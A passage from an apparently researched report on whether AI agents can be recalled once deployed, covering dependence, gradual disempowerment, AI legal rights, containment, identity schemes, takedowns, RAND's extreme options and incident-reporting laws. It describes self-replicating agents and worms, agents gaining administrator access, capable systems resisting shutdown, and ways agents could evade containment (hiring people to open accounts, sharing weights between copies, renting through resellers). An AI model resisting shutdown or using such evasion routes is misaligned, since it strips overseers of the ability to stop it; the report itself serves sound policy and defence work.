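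Perez judged none of these 972 cases impossible to stop in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In another 506, there was a technical way to stop it, but nobody had the legal authority to make the operator use it. The technology to stop the system was missing in only 126.

These numbers are rough because two language models did most of the coding, and they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Few of the incidents involved agents. Among the 35 autonomous systems for which no stop was available, 30 lacked the technology for one, and most of those 30 were vehicles or robots. The overall pattern, in which the law is usually missing rather than the technology, may therefore not apply to agents.

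### Losing the means to do without agents

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system and its access to the machines, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The hospitals that dismissed the people who ordered drugs and scheduled staff by hand would be in this position. They could ask those people to come back in the first month, but five years later most would have retired or found other jobs, and nobody would have trained replacements.

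Dependence can also be political or psychological. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the example of decision-makers who have staked their reputations on an AI project and so resist admitting that it has problems.

Figures on how widely people use AI are weak evidence of dependence. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes, or the share of businesses that tell the US Census Bureau they use AI, doesn't show how well those organisations could manage without it. A company whose agents write nearly all its code would have to switch them off for a while to find out whether it would lose a few weeks of progress or be left with code that none of its engineers understand.

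Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but said it was complying, and apologised for disrupting a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It restored full access 19 days later, on July 1.

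The episode shows that a government can get a popular closed model withdrawn quickly, even when its developer disagrees. We can learn little from it about dependence, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Anthropic's other models remained available, and customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Nobody has yet tried withdrawing every model from a company that has relied on them for years.

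### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
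3. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may be better than people at earning the reward.
5. Drift in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI, for example, can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could end up unable to affect important outcomes or even to secure their basic needs.

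A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore its citizens.

This process would make a recall more expensive and weaken the people most likely to demand one. It could also begin before agents can do the work, because once companies and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, and those skills can start to disappear.

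Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People might also notice the drift by asking trustworthy AI advisers where a policy was leading. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* questions how much control AI would take from people, since most of a country's citizens already can't reliably get a company to turn off a data centre.

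Jedlička's objection is strong while AI still needs people. Workers who object to agents can strike, and governments have to take those strikes seriously. But if agents did nearly all the work, a strike would stop very little. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore be wrong that people wouldn't resist, but right that resistance would become less effective the longer people waited.

### Why it is costly to withdraw first

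*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* assumes that engineers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked. It still describes eight ways people could permanently lose control, and competition plays a part in several of them.

Suppose two firms share a market worth $20 million a year and discover a dangerous fault in the agents they both use. If both keep their agents or both withdraw them, they split the market equally. If only one withdraws, its share falls to $4 million and its rival's rises to $16 million. Each firm that keeps its agents running also causes an average of $4 million a year in damage to itself and another $4 million to its rival. With these invented figures, the firms' yearly profits in millions of dollars are:

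| | Firm B keeps its agents | Firm B withdraws its agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its agents** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 12, B: 0 |
| **Firm A withdraws its agents** | A: 0, B: 12 | A: 10, B: 10 |

Each firm earns $2 million more by keeping its agents, whatever the other does. So both keep them and earn $2 million each, although they would earn $10 million each if both withdrew them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm is reckless or ill-informed.

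Fairly small changes can reverse the result. A fine of more than $2 million a year for keeping the agents would make withdrawal the better choice whatever the other firm did. Making each firm pay for the damage it does to its rival would also be enough. Having trained staff in reserve would work too, if it let a firm that withdrew alone keep more than $6 million of the market instead of $4 million.

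The firms might also cooperate without any of these changes if they expect to face the same choice every year. A firm that broke an agreement to withdraw would gain $2 million in the first year, but it would lose $8 million in every later year if its rival then brought its own agents back. The threat of retaliation works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and if one good year isn't enough to drive the rival out of business. *The many paths* treats the choice as a one-off, in which the best plan is to let everyone else shut down their AI, outcompete them, and only then shut down your own.

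Rival states would find it harder to escape the dilemma than rival firms would, because no authority can reliably fine them and each would struggle to check that the other's data centres had stopped. But states have solved similar problems. In 1974, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited CFC production and restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out less attractive. A fund later helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, 36 years after the first warning.

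Phasing out leaded petrol took even longer. The United States began in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Both cases show that countries can give up a technology their industries depend on, but far too slowly for an emergency. Manufacturers also had substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators or cars. Replacing faulty agents with better ones would be a similar change, but giving the work back to people would be much harder.

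### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, a model it had launched in May 2024, from most ChatGPT users on August 7, 2025, when it made GPT-5 the standard model. Many users rejected the replacement, thousands protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed an attachment to it as a friend or companion. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such reliance or attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

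OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after its first attempt, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that it had given its newer models more of the warmth people liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. The protests continued, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision again. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026.

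Even then, OpenAI offered an older version of GPT-4o to software developers, according to Wu. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that some users had built their own versions before the retirement.

A vocal minority therefore delayed the withdrawal by six months but could not prevent it. Six months would be a long time if the model were dangerous, though OpenAI might then have refused to bring it back, and fewer users might have asked. The protest is better evidence of how resistance can arise than of how long it could delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model doesn't want to be kept. If companies keep the models that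 people are attached to, attachment helps a model last, just as being hard to replace does in Hendrycks's argument about selection.

### Advice about shutdown, and owners who remove the switch

Agents could also affect a decision about their own shutdown through ordinary advice. A system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, according to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026). A test before release might show that no single answer can do much harm, yet miss this growth in influence. Suppose a minister asks what it would cost to switch off the agents in the country's ports. If agents prepare the estimate, and people at the ministry no longer know enough to check it, the agents have largely made the decision, even if they did so through an honest mistake.

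Owners might remove the switch themselves. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A company that fears such sabotage has a reason to make its agents harder to stop. *The many paths* lists this worry among the reasons people might give up the power to shut down their own AI. Better checks on who is giving the order would guard against sabotage without removing the switch.

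### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways for safety reasons. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided.

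Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

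The case is good evidence for Jedlička's view that institutions push back. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, and against a company that was expanding quickly. But most conditions were favourable. Waymo already needed a permit, so the DMV only had to change its terms. One company controlled every car. Passengers could take a slower route, drive themselves or call a human driver, so nobody was stranded.

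The restriction was also narrow, since Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where Fortune reported they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Taking them off those streets as well would be a harder test, especially if cities came to have few human taxi drivers left.

### Would legal rights for AI make a recall harder?

The DMV could restrict Waymo's cars without considering what the cars were owed, because they are property, as AI agents are. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that treating AI systems as property will become dangerous once they can plan and act as well as people. A company has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system can foresee this and has an incentive to resist, which gives people a further reason to act first. They model the conflict as another prisoner's dilemma,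 in which each side does better by trying to disempower the other, although both would prefer peace.

They propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might, for example, give an AI system some computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason not to fight. They don't think a right not to be switched off would work by itself. People couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI grew more capable, and the right would benefit AI systems only at people's expense.

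Under this proposal, people could still have a legal right to use the switch, but a recall could become harder in other ways. An agent with its own money could rent its own servers and pay for lawyers. If it were halfway through contracts with 4,000 customers, each of them would have a reason to oppose its shutdown. The Future of Life Institute quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that legal personhood could produce successful corporations with no humans behind them, which would lobby politicians and sue people. *The many paths* warns that a right against arbitrary shutdown could become almost impossible to repeal if a country put it in an unamendable part of its constitution.

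Lawmakers could try to grant AI systems rights while keeping the power to recall them. Courts can already freeze a company's assets or dissolve it, and Alexander and Simon suggest that people could suspend an AI system without deleting it. But Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AI systems being able to trust that people will honour their deals. The more easily a government can set those deals aside, the less reason a capable system has to cooperate.

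The case against such rights is stronger for current agents. In the shutdown tests, models usually accepted being switched off when given a clear instruction to do so, so there is little conflict for property and contracts to prevent. Granting these rights now would make it harder to stop agents that cause harm, to reduce a danger that depends on much more capable systems.

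## What containment options remain, before and after agents spread?

A government willing to switch agents off still needs a way to do it. Every agent needs a model and a host to run on. It also needs money, unless it steals its hardware, and most agents need accounts with online services. People can restrict each of these before or after agents spread.

| What an agent needs | Measures before agents spread | Measures after agents spread |
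|---|---|---|
| A model | Secure the weights, test open-weight models before release, keep the strongest models internal | Cut off access to closed models, stop distributing open ones |
| Hosts | Check who rents servers, make cheap devices harder to break into | Shut down servers, patch infected machines, refuse new rentals |
| Money | Check who opens payment accounts | Freeze funds |
| Accounts | Tie each agent to a responsible party | Blacklist agents that break the law |

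Most of these measures already exist for other purposes, such as catching money launderers or dismantling botnets. The main exception is a system for identifying agents, which nobody has built.

### Controlling access to models

A closed model's weights are safest on machines that few employees can reach and that can send out data only slowly. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the speed of outgoing data. The limit works because weights are far larger than anything a model normally sends. Sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second but about nine days at ten megabits per second, which would give staff time to notice.

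A limit on outgoing data can't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and an agent with administrator access might be able to lift it. OpenAI's agents gained such access to some of the company's systems in July 2026. Securing weights also doesn't stop agents that can spread without copying them. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents like OpenClaw, which need to copy only a few text files, could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

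Developers can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so they have to do any testing first. They also have to allow for later changes by other people, because anyone with the weights can train away the model's safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version didn't reach the company's threshold for high risk. No rule requires all developers worldwide to do the same. Tests can also miss what better scaffolding will make possible, as the Toronto worm showed.

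Ball argues that banning open-weight models wouldn't prevent ownerless agents, and that people might want more of these models for self-defence. He has a point, because many defenders can't get access to the best closed models. But his argument is about open models in general, and it is weaker for a particular model that could spread by itself across cheap devices such as TV boxes. Attackers could use that model at once, while most owners of the devices would never use it to defend them.

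Developers can also keep their strongest models to themselves. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from release, as Gordon Goldstein recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

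Anthropic earns money by releasing models, so it has an interest in that answer. The attack on Hugging Face still supports the answer, because nearly all the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Keeping the model internal did make it easier to stop, since no customers depended on it. But an internal model may work close to the servers that hold its own weights, and outside researchers have little chance to examine it.

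### Checking who rents servers and moves money

Cloud companies could verify the identity of anyone who rents enough compute to run a capable model, as banks in most countries must do for their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this for foreign customers in January 2024. Many hosting companies now rent servers to anyone with a working payment card.

Identity checks can help even if some agents get past them, because they make each new copy more expensive. In the earlier example, each copy had to earn $39 a day to keep the population steady. If having to buy a stolen identity raised the cost of starting a copy from $100 to $300, each copy would have to earn $69 a day. If defenders also doubled the removal rate, it would have to earn $114. Together, the two measures add $75 to the daily earnings each copy needs, compared with $30 for the checks alone and $15 for faster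 removal alone.

An agent could avoid the checks by paying a person to open accounts, as money launderers do. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. An agent could also look for a company that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check who its customers are.

Deciding which customers to check is difficult too. Ball thinks nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing power anonymously, but the Toronto worm's model needed only one high-end GPU. A rule that covered rentals of a single GPU would also cover many students and hobbyists.

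Qu and colleagues suggest that providers could also look for unusual patterns of automated renting, charge more for fully automated use, or require a human to confirm sensitive steps. An account that rents a server in a new country every five days and installs the same files on each would stand out. But legitimate companies also let agents rent servers, and as more of them do, automated renting will become a weaker sign of a rogue agent.

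### Ball's scheme for identifying agents

Ball wants every agent to have a unique identifier that it keeps for life, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent ordered a product or contacted a business, the other party could see whose agent it was. Ownerless agents would have identifiers too, so businesses could refuse to deal with the ones that had committed crimes, and authorities could freeze those agents' assets. The other ownerless agents would be free to work and support themselves.

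People would also need identifiers, because otherwise an agent could pose as a person. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, so he suggests people could prove to a social-media site that they are human without revealing who they are. He would also stop ownerless agents from buying houses or operating construction equipment, at least by default.

The scheme could identify either individual instances or whole models. If it identified instances, an agent that businesses had blacklisted could start a copy with a new identifier, unless new identifiers were hard to get. If it identified models, businesses could blacklist every ownerless agent running on a model once enough of them had committed crimes. Ball thinks this would give the agents that do AI research a reason to make later models behave well. But blacklisting a whole model would also punish harmless agents, and people who had downloaded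 an open-weight model could alter it until checks could no longer identify it.

Copying causes another problem. If an agent proves its identity with a secret key in its files, every copy has the key too. A registry might reveal that one identifier was in use in 40 places at once, but only if businesses checked it every time they dealt with an agent.

Ball admits that nobody is close to building such a system. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and thinks a start-up or non-profit might do better. A good system would be most effective at limiting agents that depend on ordinary businesses for hosting and income. It would do little about a worm running on stolen hardware, because the worm wouldn't need to do business with anyone.

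### Should governments ban ownerless agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* takes a much stricter view. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face wrote it more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mitchell and her colleagues sort AI systems into five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. They argue that developers should stop short of the highest level and build semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

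Mitchell and colleagues focus on how much an agent can do without people, while Ball focuses on who answers for it. A bank's coding agent that writes and runs its own programs might count as fully autonomous, yet the bank can switch it off. An ownerless agent that only chose from a fixed set of tools would rank one level lower in autonomy, even if nobody could switch it off. A ban meant to prevent irrecoverable agents would therefore have to cover agents' access to money and hosts as well as their ability to write code.

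Ball argues that a ban would push ownerless agents into crime, and he compares it to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the problems of the drug trade worse. The comparison is imperfect because people wanted drugs before governments banned them, while ownerless agents exist only if somebody releases them or lets them escape. A ban on release could therefore reduce their number, and Ball thinks deliberate release may one day be a crime. Governments could punish people who release such agents and still let the agents register.

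Registration would give agents some reason to obey the law, because nobody would be trying to remove those that obeyed it. In the earlier example, a registered agent could survive on $24 a day, while an unregistered one would have to earn $39 to replace lost copies. But if fraud paid $60 a day, unregistered agents could cover their losses and still multiply. Defenders would have to remove more than 36% of them every day to make fraud unsustainable. Ball's scheme therefore needs strong enforcement against unregistered agents, much as a ban would.

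Registered agents could become harder to recall over time, since they would build up savings and attract customers who would object to losing them. A registry would at least show where many of them were. Governments could require a working off-switch for registration, but an agent that accepted this would no longer be fully self-sovereign.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving ownerless agents a limited form of legal personality. People could sue such an agent, and courts could fine it or make it carry insurance or post a bond, without granting it anything like human rights. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could let people blame an agent for harm they caused themselves. They prefer using an agent's funds to pay for damage, while keeping anyone liable who materially helped deploy it or benefited from its deployment. A court could then compensate victims even if nobody knew who released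 the agent, as long as the court could reach the agent's money.

### Making household devices harder to infect

Manufacturers can make it harder for worms to spread by giving each device its own password, closing connections that owners don't need and sending security updates automatically. Some governments require some of these measures. Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on new connected devices since April 2024, and the main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply from December 2027.

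These rules do little about boxes that are already in people's homes, and inspectors can't easily check devices that small sellers ship from abroad. Internet providers could disconnect infected devices or block their traffic, but this would anger customers. Still, fixing half of the vulnerable devices can be enough to make a worm die out, as in the earlier example.

The benefit is less certain against the kind of AI worm that Zhou and Freeman describe, which might find a new way into devices whose makers have fixed only the best-known flaws.

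### Finding and removing agents that have spread

Police, hosting companies and security researchers already work together to take down botnets, and could do the same with agents. They would first have to find the agents. Verma argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. The next step would be to remove as many copies as possible at once, so that the rest had little time to react.

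Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly across 20 hosting companies, and 17 of the companies shut down their copies on the same morning. The other three take weeks to answer. That leaves 150 copies, which would grow back to 1,000 in about 39 days at the earlier example's growth rate of 5% a day. If all 20 companies had acted, the takedown might have ended the outbreak. Governments could agree in advance on whom to call at each company and what evidence the company needs before it acts.

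To refuse compute to agents that try to rent again, hosting companies could share the payment details, files and patterns of behaviour that identified them. This works less well once agents change their files or rent through server resellers. It also risks cutting off innocent customers who run the same open-weight model.

Patching a flaw stops a worm from using it again but doesn't remove the copies already on infected machines. Someone also has to clean those machines, and with Conficker many people never did. Patches would be even less useful against agents that rent their hosts instead of breaking in.

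The companies that distribute models could also help. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could either carry its model's weights or download them again from a public site. Downloading them makes the worm smaller, but it lets the site block the downloads or use them to find infected devices. A worm's creator could avoid this by having the copies pass the weights to one another, but this would create much more traffic between them.

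It is easy to freeze money that agents keep in banks or in the largest stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar, because banks and the companies behind those coins can block accounts. Nobody can freeze ordinary bitcoin. Qu and colleagues note that under a network's rules, no one can disable a wallet, although exchanges can refuse to turn its contents into dollars. An agent could still spend cryptocurrency with companies that accept it directly. Freezing funds is most useful when many copies of an agent share one wallet, and it doesn't help against a worm that doesn't pay for anything.

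Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, to search records for signs of agents and to clean infected machines. The first is already happening. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Defenders have an advantage because they can use the strongest closed models legally and on good hardware. But finding a flaw doesn't fix the machines that have it, and an attacker may need only those whose owners are slow to update them.

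### RAND's assessment of extreme measures

Suppose all of this fails, and agents that threaten human survival are spreading around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of the American research organisation RAND considers three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice. The paper leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, although Vermeer thinks these would probably be better if people knew where the agents were.

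One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal walls and no windows would cut the pulse's strength to a tenth, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities have especially good shielding.

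A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and how long is unknown.

The pulses might damage power grids more reliably than computers. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight any agents that survived or came back from stored copies. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the pulses for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option.

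A government might try to stop agents from copying themselves and coordinating by shutting down the internet. The companies that run the internet's main networks constantly tell other networks which addresses they can reach. If these companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of them at the same time, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the country.

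The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 13 servers went down, stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and an agent could use numerical addresses instead of names.

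Governments could also try to cut the physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would still get through by satellite and over large companies' own connections.

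None of these shutdowns would remove any agents. People would still have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to organise the work, while payments, emergency services and factories were also disrupted.

Vermeer is somewhat more hopeful about specialised AI, though he calls the idea highly speculative. His "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. But the hunter/killer AI would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent, and people might lose control of it too.

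A simple version of the hunter appeared in 2003, when a worm called Welchia broke into Windows computers to delete another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's fix. Welchia created so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help. Digital vermin would be more disruptive because their purpose is to use up resources. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without one, people couldn't recall the vermin either.

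Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options, starting with specialised AI, then limiting the internet, and using nuclear weapons only as a last resort. That order helps because hunter AIs that spread over the internet need it to be working. But he doubts that even the combination would be enough.

His pessimism applies to a very capable AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware. The options might work better against much weaker agents, like those in the replication experiments, but the damage would be much harder to justify. A worm built on a small model might rely on domain names, for example, and stop spreading if they disappeared. But few governments would shut down hospitals' systems and card payments to get rid of a worm that was sending spam from TV boxes.

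### Preparing for an emergency

Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, because hurried measures by one country alone are risky and unlikely to be enough. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that little of this planning exists. AI companies' safety policies differ on when to escalate a problem, and nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before people detect it.

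They recommend that companies write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. Governments should agree on what counts as a loss of control, track compute, protect whistleblowers and consider requiring companies to report incidents. The threshold for reporting could be simple. For example, a company might have to call a government hotline within an hour of finding a working copy of its model on a machine it didn't control. Staff wouldn't have to decide whether the agent was dangerous or had meant to escape.

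Knowing who is behind an attack is also important. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through global infrastructure with no known motive. Participants found that correct attribution was essential to an international response. A government that blamed a rival state could start a conflict with the country whose help it most needed. The confusion was realistic, since Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved when it announced its break-in in July 2026.

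The United States is only partly prepared. The Center for a New American Security (2025) wrote that the government's AI Action Plan was an ambitious foundation but left questions about implementation and authority. China could adapt the system it has used for other emergencies since the early 2000s, which assigns responsibilities in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes this but concentrates on preventing disasters, comparing its measures to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. That emphasis makes sense if, as Vermeer's paper suggests, there is no good way to respond once a disaster has begun.

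Planners should also consider outbreaks that never fully end, such as a worm that lingers on household devices. People would have to limit the harm, as they do with ordinary malware. Anthropic (2026) calls for governments, industry and civil society to invest together in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. A hospital with offline backups and staff who can work without its computers is better prepared for an attack by agents or by a criminal gang. Such measures reduce the damage from agents that remain, but they don't help anyone recall them.

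### What laws and commitments require

Recent AI laws and commitments mostly require companies to plan for dangerous incidents and report them. Only the European rules explicitly mention recall.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Does it provide for recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
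| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None announced | None announced |

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess the risk of losing control of their most advanced models. If they find a model's risks unacceptable, they have to take suitable measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling it. They also have to report a serious security breach within five days, including any case where a model copies its own weights to an outside system. Meta refused to sign, but it is still subject to the AI Act, which allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict,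 withdraw or recall a model.

A company can obey such a request fully only if nobody else has saved a copy of the model's weights.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. But its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if the incident meets another test, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition might not cover an agent that quietly copied itself to a thousand rented servers.

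New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its shorter deadline for reporting incidents could matter a lot. A population that doubled every day and a half, like the Toronto worm, would grow fourfold in 72 hours, tenfold in five days and about a thousandfold in 15 days. Even the shortest deadline starts only once the company has noticed the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January case.

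Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under the White House accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require companies to practise a recall and let auditors time it, which would be easy to add for closed models.

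It is hard to say how much these rules will help. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because the effectiveness of such measures was still uncertain. The two state laws and the accord also apply mainly to large developers. Someone who builds a self-funding agent from a small open-weight model and releases it anonymously would not have to publish anything or hire an auditor. Ordinary laws against hacking and fraud might apply, but they don't make anyone responsible for finding all the copies.

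## What evidence would show that deployment can no longer be reversed?

If nobody is responsible for finding all the copies of an agent, nobody may notice when there are too many to recall. Suppose defenders can remove 500 copies a day, and copying adds 5% a day to the population. Defenders can shrink the population only while it is below 10,000 copies. A population that starts at 100 and meets no resistance would reach 10,000 in about three months, and nothing unusual would happen on that day. Removal would succeed if it began two weeks before then but fail if it began two weeks after, and defenders might think they had started in time in either case.

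A failed recall also doesn't necessarily show that recall is impossible. The Conficker worm survived for years, but few people were trying hard to clean the infected machines, so we can't tell much from its survival about whether a thorough clean-up would have worked.

A search that finds no rogue copies isn't conclusive either. If investigators inspect 3,000 servers chosen at random from a million and find none, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,000 of the million servers contain copies.

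Defenders could test how thorough their searches are by planting harmless test copies, much as software testers sometimes plant known bugs to see how many their colleagues catch. If a search finds 45 of 50 test copies and the real population still recovers every time, poor searching is an unlikely explanation. Finding only five would mainly show that the search needs to improve. The method works only if the test copies are about as hard to find as the real ones.

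### Five things to measure

| Measure | What it would show | Who could collect it | Latest known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running with no identifiable operator | Whether there are agents that nobody can be asked to stop | Hosting companies, internet providers, security researchers | None publicly confirmed, but nobody publishes a count |
| Survival time of those copies after discovery | Whether removal can keep pace with copying | Hosting companies, police | Unknown |
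| Cheapest hardware that runs a self-sustaining agent | How many machines could be hosts | Government testers, universities, AI companies | Unknown, though a worm's model has run on one high-end GPU |
| Time to complete a recall drill | Whether people can stop every copy when they try | AI companies and outside auditors | Unknown for a full recall |
| Time to restore human operation of a service | Whether people could afford a recall | Regulators, and organisations that use agents | Unknown |

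A count of copies without an identifiable operator would include some whose operators are hiding. This makes little difference to a recall, because defenders can't ask a hidden operator to stop a copy either. To estimate how many copies they have missed, defenders could use ecologists' method for counting fish. Suppose one security company finds 60 copies, another finds 50, and ten are on both lists. The second company found a sixth of the first company's copies, so if the searches were independent, its 50 are probably about a sixth of the total, which would be about 300. If both companies looked in the same easy places, the true number is higher.

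Average survival times can hide the copies that matter most. If 95% of copies are gone within a day of discovery and the rest last six months, the average is only about ten days. Defenders should also report how long the last few copies survive, counting any that are still running. If these times grew from one outbreak to the next while defenders worked just as hard, recall would be getting harder.

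The cheaper the hardware an agent can run on, the more hosts it is likely to have. Nobody has shown that an agent can sustain itself on any hardware outside a laboratory, but a model that needs a data centre today may not need one for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU trail the best models by a year or less. Anthropic forecasts that small models, which can run on still cheaper machines, will soon pass its replication test.

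### What a recall drill would have to include

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safety measures, in November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an instruction.

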